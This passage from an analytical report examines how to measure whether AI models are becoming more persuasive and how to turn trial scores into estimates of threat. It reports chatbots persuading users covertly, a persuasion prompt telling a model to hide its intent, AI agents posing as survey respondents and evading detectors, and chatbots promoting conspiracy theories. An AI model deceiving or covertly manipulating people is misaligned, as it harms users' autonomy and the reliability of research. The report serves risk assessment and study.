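|---|---|---|
| Same size, new post-training | Almost no change | Could gain or lose several points |
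| Ten times the compute | Gains about 1.6 points | The gain from scale may be hard to see |
| Accuracy | Should improve with size | Could fall as persuasion rises |
| When to test | Mainly when a larger model appears | After every update |

The evidence for the scale account is better controlled, since the Levers study compared many models with the same post-training. Its forecasts are less certain because they extend a curve beyond the models researchers have tested. In the single-message study, the best-fitting curve predicted a gain of less than 1 point from the next tenfold increase in size. Another curve, which fitted only slightly worse, predicted that larger future models could gain as much as 5 points.

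The post-training account better explains the scores of commercial versions, including why GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 scored lower than the smaller March version of GPT-4o. But it is based on a handful of models, all from 2025 or earlier, and it can't predict whether the next change will make a model more or less persuasive.

The accounts are compatible, since scale could produce a slow upward trend while post-training moves individual versions well above or below it. A rise of 3 points between two versions released a few months apart would then be more likely to come from post-training than from scale, because few developers increase compute 95-fold in that time.

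Testers can check this when a developer publishes its models before and after post-training. They would give the old and new base models the same general training, as in the Levers study, and then test these models and the developer's finished versions. Suppose the uniformly trained models score 6 (old) and 7 (new) points, while the finished versions score 8 and 12. Scale and other changes in the general stage would then account for about 1 point of the 4-point rise, and post-training for the other 3. With closed models, only the developer can run this test.

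## Linking results collected at different times

Suppose a model moves attitudes by 14 points in a spring trial, and its successor moves them by 17 points in an autumn trial. The 3-point difference may come from something other than the model. The autumn participants may be older or hold different opinions, and they have had another six months to get used to chatbots. A strike or an election may have changed how they think about an issue. The tester may also have picked easier issues, and some of the answers may come from software instead of people.

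Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of participants can matter. They wanted to compare chatbots with a campaign advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but because of a technical fault their participants saw a blank page instead. So they used the result of an earlier experiment, in which such an advertisement had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. The people in that experiment differed somewhat from the new participants in age, politics and other characteristics. When the researchers weighted the earlier sample to resemble the new one, the estimated effect fell to 5.9 points.

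Weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers measured in both studies. It cannot remove the effect of a news story or of people's growing experience with AI.

### Survey answers that come from software

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that take part in a survey company's panel without human involvement. The best evidence concerns people who use a chatbot for help. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched records of 712,930 submissions with ChatGPT histories donated by survey workers. About 1% of the submissions involved AI, with no detectable increase over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.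 People who share their chat histories may not be typical, but the lack of a detectable increase is reassuring for comparisons between years.

Researchers disagree about the risk from AI agents posing as survey participants. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. It could also guess what a study was meant to find and answer accordingly, which would be especially damaging in a persuasion trial. Rothschild and colleagues object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a convincing account on a platform that tracks its members.

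Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which outsiders cannot check. A Prolific employee also co-wrote the reply to Westwood.

A tester who moved from one of the better platforms to Mechanical Turk could therefore measure a drop in persuasion that isn't real. Suppose a model shifts real people by 14 points and has no effect on bots. The measured effect is 13.9 points if 1% of participants are bots and 11.8 points if 16% are. Bots that try to confirm the researchers' hypothesis would raise the measured effect instead.

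Changing the screening method can cause similar problems. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), one method flagged about 31% of recent responses as AI-generated, while another flagged 2% to 3%. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of screening 11,114 survey respondents and found that none reliably solved the problem of bogus respondents. Matching people to a voter register increased the error because it removed genuine respondents. Testers should use the same platform and screening rules in every round, and keep the unscreened data so they can apply new rules to old rounds.

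### Testing versions together or through an anchor

The most reliable remedy is to test the old and new versions in the same round and assign participants to them at random. Both versions are then tested during the same news events, on the same issues and with about the same share of bots among the participants. Bots would still make a real difference look smaller, but they would not create a false one. This design makes the comparison of two GPT-4o versions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* especially informative.

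Testing versions together becomes impossible once a developer withdraws the old one. The tester can then use an anchor model, an unchanged model that takes part in every round:

Anchored gain = (new version − anchor in round 2) − (old version − anchor in round 1)

If the new version leads the anchor by 6 points and the old one led it by 3, the anchored gain is 3 points. This calculation assumes that the anchor is unchanged and that the other changes between rounds shifted the anchor's score and the other models' scores by the same number of points.

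The first assumption is safest with an open-weight model whose files the tester keeps, because a commercial model can change while its name stays the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places 733 model versions on one scale and avoids this problem by treating a name that points to an updated model as a separate version.

The second assumption is rarely exactly true. In the bot example, suppose the old version and the anchor both shift real people by 14 points and the new version shifts them by 18. If the share of bots rises from 1% to 16% between rounds, the raw gain is 1.3 points. The anchored gain is 3.4 points, which is much closer to the true gain of 4 points but still too small, because bots shrink large effects by more points than small ones.

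### Anchor items

Testers can also link rounds through anchor items, which are questions or issues that stay the same while others change. Schools use this approach to compare pupils who sat different exams. The usual method is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, applies a version of it to AI models that have taken different benchmarks (standard tests):

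Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in capability can therefore add 20 points on one benchmark and 47 on another.

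The method needs overlap between tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula does not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so they fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch's current index instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure that first estimates the scale from ten anchor benchmarks and then holds those benchmarks fixed, so that newer benchmarks with few scores cannot distort the scale.

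In a persuasion trial, the items would be the issues. Suppose an old version won over 40% of the people who disagreed with it. In the next round, the tester keeps half the issues and replaces the rest. The new version wins over 50% of people on the retained issues and 62% on the new ones. If the retained issues have a difficulty of 0 and every slope is 1, the old version's ability is ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 and the new version's is 0. The new issues have a difficulty of −0.49, so the old version would have won over about

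1 / (1 + e^(−(−0.41 + 0.49))) ≈ 52%

of people on them. Of the 22 points between 40% and 62%, about 12 come from the easier issues and 10 from the better model.

But this assumes that the retained issues are as difficult as before. The difficulty of changing someone's mind depends on the person, so it can change from one year to the next in a way that the difficulty of a mathematics question does not. If people become more stubborn, every retained issue gets harder, and the formula underestimates the new model. Anchor items are therefore enough for an automated test with fixed questions and a fixed judge, but a trial with people also needs an anchor model.

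A single ability score can also hide differences between issues. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Similarly, a model could get better at arguing about immigration but not about wages. Testers should therefore keep the results for each issue. Ho and colleagues lacked results for individual questions because many benchmarks publish only averages.

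### Grok 4 as an anchor

Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants in total. A chatbot argued with each participant in the AI groups about one of two policies: raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The control group mostly watched an unrelated video. The main measure was the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterward, so an effect of 0.159 means this share was 15.9 percentage points higher than in the control group.

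The researchers replaced three of the four models between the experiments but kept Grok 4, which can therefore serve as an anchor. These are the effects for the minimum wage, in percentage points:

| Model in August → model in November | August | November | Raw gain | Anchored gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 → Grok 4 | 12.7 | 10.7 | −2.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.7 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
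| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.5 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.6 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

By the raw scores, Claude barely improved and Gemini got slightly worse. With Grok as the anchor, all three developers' models improved. But each anchored gain combines the errors of four measurements. For Claude, the standard error is

√(1.2² + 1.4² + 1.1² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.6 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 8 points. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the models in each experiment share a control group and any error in that group cancels out. Judging by the group sizes, the standard error is closer to 2.2 points. With that figure, GPT's gain would be just large enough to be statistically significant, while the other two could still easily be due to chance.

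The three gains are also not independent evidence, because they all depend on Grok's fall of 2.0 points. That fall has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it may be due to chance. If Grok's November score was low by chance, the anchored gains are too high for all three developers.

Grok may also have changed. Chen, Kalla and Le give no dated version name for it, and its median output per conversation fell from 648 words to 579, although conversations became slightly longer. An update to the model or a change in what participants said to it could explain the drop. A tester can easily check for changes in the model by sending the anchor the same saved prompts in each round and comparing the replies.

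### Finding better-matched groups

The researchers also changed the task. In August, the chatbots argued against the higher minimum wage and for the lower tuition fees, whatever the participant thought. In November, they always argued against the participant's own view. The November participants were about three and a half years older on average than the August participants.

The appendix reports the November results separately by the side that the chatbot argued, so it is possible to compare groups that heard the same side in both experiments:

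| | Minimum wage, arguing against: raw gain | Anchored gain | Tuition, arguing for: raw gain | Anchored gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | −2.5 | – | +0.3 | – |
| Claude | +0.3 | +2.8 | +9.0 | +8.7 |
| GPT | +2.3 | +4.8 | +3.5 | +3.2 |
| Gemini | −0.7 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 |

The anchored gains have margins of error of about 5 points for the minimum wage and 7 for tuition. All six are positive, but only Claude's gain on tuition clearly exceeds its margin.

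Even these groups don't quite match, because the August participants included people who already agreed with the chatbot. This probably matters little for the minimum wage, because the size of the errors suggests that most of the November participants supported the increase and so heard arguments against it. It matters more for tuition, where opinion was more divided. Someone who already supports the policy cannot become a new supporter, so testing only opponents increases the share of participants each model could win over. If Claude is better than Grok at talking to people who disagree, the change of audience could have produced part of its 8.7-point gain. Chen, Kalla and Le could check this by reanalysing the August data for only the participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot.

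The raw gains also depend on the choice of measure. On the five-point opinion scale the researchers also used, GPT's effect on views of the minimum wage rose by 0.17 points between the matched groups and Claude's by 0.13, both statistically significant increases. But the effect of Grok 4, supposedly the same model both times, rose by 0.10. Subtracting that rise leaves anchored gains of only 0.07 and 0.03 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.15. A tester without an anchor would have reported clear progress that may have come mostly from the change in participants.

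### Did greater capability make the models more persuasive?

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. Their results make some increase likely, at least for Claude, but do not establish its cause. The researchers did not measure capability in either experiment, and they did not test the old and new versions of a model together.

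Comparing different developers' models also gives little support for the claim. Ho and colleagues estimated Grok 4's general capability at 2.51 and Claude Opus 4's at 2.26, yet Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, was more persuasive than Grok 4 on both issues. Capability may still help within one developer's range, but differences in post-training could also explain the gains. Any gain from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 could also come from choosing a larger model rather than from progress between generations, because Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster models.

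The conclusion that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements is better supported. For tuition, the researchers tested both in the same experiment, and the chatbots' average effect was 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. But the chatbots had several minutes of each participant's attention, while the advertisement was a 43-second video.

### How the prompt can reverse the ranking

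The researchers randomly gave each model either a plain prompt, which asked it to persuade the participant, or the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the Levers study (the information prompt). In the November experiment, the information prompt helped some models and hurt others:

| Model | Effect with plain prompt (points) | Effect with information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
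| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. These averages have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt on both issues, whichever side it argued. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with that prompt in August. Claude gained from the information prompt only on the minimum wage.

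The choice of prompt also changes which developer seems to have made progress. For arguments against the minimum wage, the anchored gain with the plain prompt was 8.1 points for GPT and 0.1 for Claude. With the information prompt, it was 1.2 points for GPT and 4.3 for Claude. The published standard errors imply margins of about 6 points, but these are probably too narrow. Grok's standard error in November was smaller for each prompt separately (1.3 points) than for both together (1.6 points), although each prompt had only about half the participants.

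Chen, Kalla and Le looked for an explanation in the conversations. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 more often urged people to take action, such as calling a representative, and attitudes changed more in conversations where it did this more. But the change in attitude could have come first, since a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only after someone has started to agree. The prompts also differed in more than their use of facts. The plain prompt included an instruction to reply concisely, while the information prompt included an instruction not to reveal the attempt to persuade. We cannot tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

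A tester could give every version the same prompt or use the best prompt for each. A shared prompt shows what happens when a user switches to a new model but keeps the same habits, though it may suit one version better than another. Using each version's best prompt is closer to what a determined propagandist would do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a similar choice in Epoch AI's index, which takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. With the better of the two prompts for each model, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly equal, at 20.4 and 20.3 points.

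The best-prompt method can create a false gain. Suppose eight prompts work equally well and the tester measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the eight scores will be about 2 points too high on average, by chance. If the tester tried only one prompt on the old version, the new version would appear about 2 points more persuasive even if the two were identical.

It is best to report both a common-prompt score and a best-prompt score. For the first, the tester should give every version, including the anchor, at least two of the same prompts. For the second, the tester should try the same number of prompts on each version, choose the best prompt using one group of participants and measure its effect on another.

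### How many participants a comparison needs

When a tester compares two versions in the same round, the number of participants needed for each version is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers after adjusting for their initial opinions and other characteristics. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ.

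A reasonable target is 1.6 points, roughly the gain that the Levers study associated with ten times as much computing power. The group sizes and standard errors for the minimum wage in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments imply a spread of about 31 points. With these values,

n = 2 × 2.8² × 31² / 1.6² ≈ 5,900

participants per version, or about 11,800 in total. The Levers study measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than as a yes-or-no outcome, so the spread in a similar trial could be different. If it were 20 points, 2,450 participants per version would be enough. A tester should estimate the spread in a pilot study, since doubling it quadruples the number of people needed.

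Linking two rounds through an anchor costs much more:

| Design | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions in one round | 2 | 5,900 | 11,800 |
| Old version and anchor in one round, new version and anchor in the next | 4 | 11,800 | 47,100 |

The anchored design needs four times as many people in total because it has twice as many groups and each must be twice as large. The larger sample compensates only for chance variation, and does not help if the anchor has changed or if the new conditions affect the models differently.

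In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, each model had about 980 conversations on the minimum wage in August and 630 in November. With those numbers, an anchored gain needed to be about 6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and all three gains in the first table are smaller than that. If the researchers had tested the old and new versions together in November, with 630 people each, they could have detected a difference of about 5 points.

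When several new versions share an anchor, the tester can reduce the error by giving the anchor a larger group. For k new versions, the most efficient anchor group is about √k times as large as each of the others. With three successors, as in November, Grok 4's group would be about 1.7 times as large as each new model's.

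## Turning scores into a measure of threat

A model with a higher score is more dangerous only if someone can use the improvement to do more harm. A fraudster who already has a convincing script gains little from a slightly better one, but a great deal from software that can hold 10,000 conversations at once. Persuasion trials test the quality of the script, but not how many people hear it, what each attempt costs or what defences might stop it.

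### Ways to express escalation

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change per generation | What users gain by switching to the new model | How long the change took, and changes within a generation |
| Change per year | How quickly defenders must adapt | Sudden jumps |
| Ratio to human persuaders | Whether a model outdoes people an actor could hire | What each costs, and how many people each can reach |
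| Cost of a given effect | What an actor can afford | Whether enough people will listen |
| Delay before open models catch up | How long a developer's safeguards can help | How harmful the ability is |

The annual rate of increase depends heavily on which version is used as the starting point. Within the GPT-4o generation, the score rose 3.1 points between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions, or about 5.4 points a year. But the March 2025 version scored only 3.3 points higher than GPT-3.5, released 28 months earlier in late 2022, which is a rise of 1.4 points a year. Publishing the dated scores is therefore safer than publishing a rate alone.

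Ratios are easy to grasp but become unstable when the human effect is small. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study with debaters and canvassers, describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations. The later figures are 21.3 points above the control group for the AI and 6.6 for canvassers, a ratio of 3.2. Allowing for the errors in both figures, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 11. The 14.7-point difference is much more precise. An advertisement like the one Chen, Kalla and Le used is also easier to keep constant than a group of people, since testers can show the same video every year.

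The cost of changing one person's mind is

Cost per changed mind = (cost of getting attention + cost of the conversation) / share of people persuaded

Suppose a conversation with a canvasser costs $5 and persuades 8% of people, while one with a chatbot costs 5 cents and persuades 5%. If getting people to take part were free, persuading one person would cost $62.50 with the canvasser and $1 with the chatbot. If it costs $4 to get each person to take part, those costs rise to $112.50 and $81, and most of the chatbot's relative advantage disappears. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) allowed for this when they compared the cost-effectiveness of chatbots and ordinary campaign methods, treating receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps.

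The delay before open models catch up with closed ones matters because users can remove an open model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months on its index of general capability.

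Neither figure measures persuasion, which depends heavily on post-training. The delay could be shorter for an actor with the data to train a small open model to persuade. Testers could measure the delay directly by including each leading open model in the same trials and noting when one first matches an older closed model.

### Expected harm

A calculation of harm also has to include the people at the other end:

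People changed = people reached × share who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that persists

Multiplying the result by the average damage per person, and by the chance that someone runs such a campaign at all, gives the expected harm. In this invented example, 15% of the effect persists, as in the policy trial after ten months:

| Campaign | People reached | Share who engage | Effect on each | People changed |
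|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 million | 2% | 10 points | 300 |
| More persuasive new version | 1 million | 2% | 12 points | 360 |
| Old version, ten times the reach | 10 million | 2% | 10 points | 3,000 |
| Old version, ten times the reach, less interested audience | 10 million | 0.5% | 10 points | 750 |

A gain of 2 points is more than the Levers study would predict from ten times the computing power, yet it adds only 60 people, while ten times the reach adds 2,700. Even if the extra audience is so uninterested that the share who engage falls by three-quarters, the old version with ten times the reach still changes more than twice as many people as the new one. Reach can also grow without any change in the model, for instance when a company builds it into a popular messaging app, and no test of the model would detect that growth.

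The formula needs adjusting for fraud. A victim who later regrets a bank transfer has still lost the money, so the share that persists is effectively 100%. The damage per person also varies enormously. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites FBI figures for 2024 that work out at about $360 per complaint about phishing or spoofing. In the same year, a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a deepfake video call (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026, *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*). A model that made such a rare fraud slightly more likely could do more damage than one that produced thousands of extra clicks on phishing links.

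### Persuasion in everyday use

Researchers pay people to take part in survey trials, so everyone is reached and nearly everyone engages. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came closer to measuring every step from reaching people to persuading them. On the question they treated as a vote on universal basic income, covert persuasion had a 1-point effect (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which may have been zero. One open conversation had a 21-point effect (16.9 to 24.9). An index of three questions showed a small effect that was only just significant.

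Missed exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments were also much shorter. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The formula for a campaign that relies on passing remarks therefore cannot simply use an effect measured in a focused conversation.

More openings to raise the subject did not clearly lead to more change. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how often the subject could come up naturally. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but there was no sign that they changed more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the interval for the difference in change was wide enough to include an increase as large as the whole average effect.

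Covert persuasion also led participants to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each question. A company that pushed harder might persuade each user more but lose some users. It would also have few natural opportunities to persuade. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

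However, the 1-point result is not an upper limit. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot a mild instruction and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. On the other hand, few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

The result applies best to a company that steers its users in the background. A swindler who starts a conversation and keeps to the subject is more like the open chatbot, but first has to get a reply.

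### Combining uncertain evidence

Testers do not know any of these factors exactly, and multiplying best guesses hides how far off the answer could be. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to track this uncertainty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones affect which. Each node has several possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, software recalculates the others.

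In their phishing example, the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. One of the nodes that lead to it is the AI's command of language, and another is the quality of the organisation's email filter. Jackson and colleagues also suggest what evidence could update such a network:

| Part of the network | Evidence that could update it |
|---|---|
| Realistic messages | Standard tests of the model, attempts to get round its refusals |
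| Choice of targets and personal details | Standard tests, reports on what attackers are doing |
| Automation | Tests of planning and tool use, black-market prices for malicious AI services |
| Number of attacks | Past counts, studies of how much AI helps attackers of different skill |
| Defences | Accuracy of detection, speed of response, refusal rates, the cost of protection |

The published network is an illustration and sets no numerical threshold. The following invented numbers show how one could work. Suppose employees open 30% of convincing malicious emails that get past the filter and 10% of unconvincing ones. The old model version writes a convincing email 60% of the time and the new one 90%, so employees open 22% and 28% respectively of the emails that reach them. Nobody is sure how good the filter is:

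| Share of emails the filter misses | Probability at first | Emails opened, old version | Emails opened, new version | Probability after a filter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 56% |
| 40% | 25% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 4% |

Suppose the rule is to act if there is more than a 10% chance that employees open over a tenth of all malicious emails. The chance is zero with the old version and 25% with the new one, so the rule requires action on the new version. The average estimate for the new version is that employees open 6.3% of the emails, so a rule to act only if the average exceeded a tenth would not have required action.

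The organisation then sends ten test emails through the filter, and one gets through. The probability of that result is 39% if the filter misses 10% of emails, but 4% if it misses 40%. The last column shows each starting probability multiplied by the probability of the result, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The chance of crossing the limit falls to 4%, and the rule no longer requires action. The model writes as well as before, but the threat to this organisation is smaller than it seemed.

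The method's main weakness is the quality of its inputs. Jackson and colleagues include the 54% click rate from the 2024 phishing trial in their evidence. With only 26 people in that group, the true rate could be from 35% to 71%, and a network should use the whole range. They also cite a fourfold rise in recorded phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period began before ChatGPT's release, and the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and that deciding which risks are intolerable is a social question rather than a statistical one.

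Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use expert opinion, giving it the weight of a certain number of imaginary observations and updating it as real ones arrive. The survey by Loth and colleagues shows why the form of the question matters. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 54 experts on AI disinformation, about 12% of the number contacted, rated threats from 1 to 7. Video deepfakes scored highest overall (6.19) and text lowest (5.57), although text scored highest for health. Most of these differences are too small to be reliable with so few respondents. Asked about the most urgent risks, 78% chose election interference using deepfake video. (One of the paper's headings instead calls voice-cloning fraud the most urgent risk, which contradicts its own figures.)

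A rating of 5.57 is not a probability, so it cannot go into a network. It would be more useful to ask experts how many of 1,000 people who receive a certain scam message would pay. The ratings do suggest that a text-only test, such as RogueGPT and JudgeGPT, covers the medium that these experts fear least overall.

### What triggers action

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) places models in green, yellow and red zones, using yellow lines to mark early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable outcomes. Developers can release a green model routinely and monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is red, developers must suspend its development or release until the risk falls. For persuasion, the laboratory measures how far a model shifts the opinions of people or other models in dialogue. It put most of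 the 18 models it tested in the yellow zone and none in the red, and found that newer models tended to have worse safety scores on persuasion.

If most models are already yellow, a more persuasive successor will probably be yellow too and trigger no new response, so a tester who wants to track escalation needs the scores behind the colours. Controlled release is also impossible for a model that anyone can already download. Thirteen of the 18 models can be downloaded, so at least some of the yellow ones must be among them.

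The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside three other risks and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability but not persuasion, so even a high persuasion score doesn't trigger extra safeguards under that version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its usage rules. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, a short summary of the change, the company planned to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and look for violations after release.

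Monitoring after release can show how many people a campaign reaches, which a laboratory test cannot. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and victims may not complain. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the conspiracy trials, people whose chatbot had promoted a theory found the chatbot more informative, and trusted AI more, than people whose chatbot had argued against one.

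OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity has no number either, but it describes an ability that testers can look for, and the framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August, after Astra came close to that level.

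Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation refers to severe harm but gives no number of points or people. The company compared Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models and found no significant rise.

Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with earlier AI can make growing risk seem normal. Suppose a trial can detect only differences of 2 points or more, and each of five versions scores 1.5 points higher than the one before. The developer could truthfully report no significant rise each time, although the fifth version would score 7.5 points above the starting point. Google DeepMind's tests also include a comparison without generative AI, which would avoid this problem if the company used it to set the threshold.

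Some company frameworks cover deception as a form of cybercrime. Jackson and colleagues report that Meta's framework covers a model that could run entire scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money, for "significantly less" than black-market services cost. Meta does not define "significantly". The AI company Magic, by contrast, uses a tenfold fall in attackers' costs as part of its threshold for hacking. A similar figure for scams would be easier to test than a phrase such as "severe harm".

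The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers who sign it to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Developers define their own levels of acceptable risk, so the code too sets no persuasion score that triggers action. Loth and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act impose the same duties for a false medical claim as for a cloned voice used in payment fraud. A threshold based on expected harm would have to treat the two differently.

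### The cases for alarm and restraint

The case for alarm is strongest for fraud and other targeted deception. Models have been more persuasive than professional persuaders, and a conversation with one costs very little. If persuasion follows the pattern of other abilities, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within months and run it without the original developer's safeguards. A swindler needs only a few people to pay, not a mass audience or a lasting change of belief. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. AISI notes that these cases do not show how effective the AI was.

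The case against inferring a large threat from high scores is strongest for mass political persuasion. Tadepalli notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue experts, so large effects should be visible by now if the trial results carried over to ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that turning the ability into influence may be harder than the trials suggest. Much of what the trials measure may also be honest argument rather than deception.

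The lack of visible effects is good evidence against shifts of 10 or 20 points, but not against a shift of 1 point, which is hard to detect with ordinary polls. A 1-point shift among 10 million voters would be 100,000 people, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects this small could matter in a close election. But their estimate of the effect on a vote is compatible with no effect, even though they chose a favourable topic and paid people to keep chatting.

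The evidence gives more reason to worry about a model that helps someone defraud a few hundred people than about one that quietly slants its answers to millions. The most useful missing figures on fraud are how many people reply to AI-run scams, how many of them pay, and how much they lose. A large rise in any of these would be a clearer sign of escalation than another 2-point gain in a persuasion trial.
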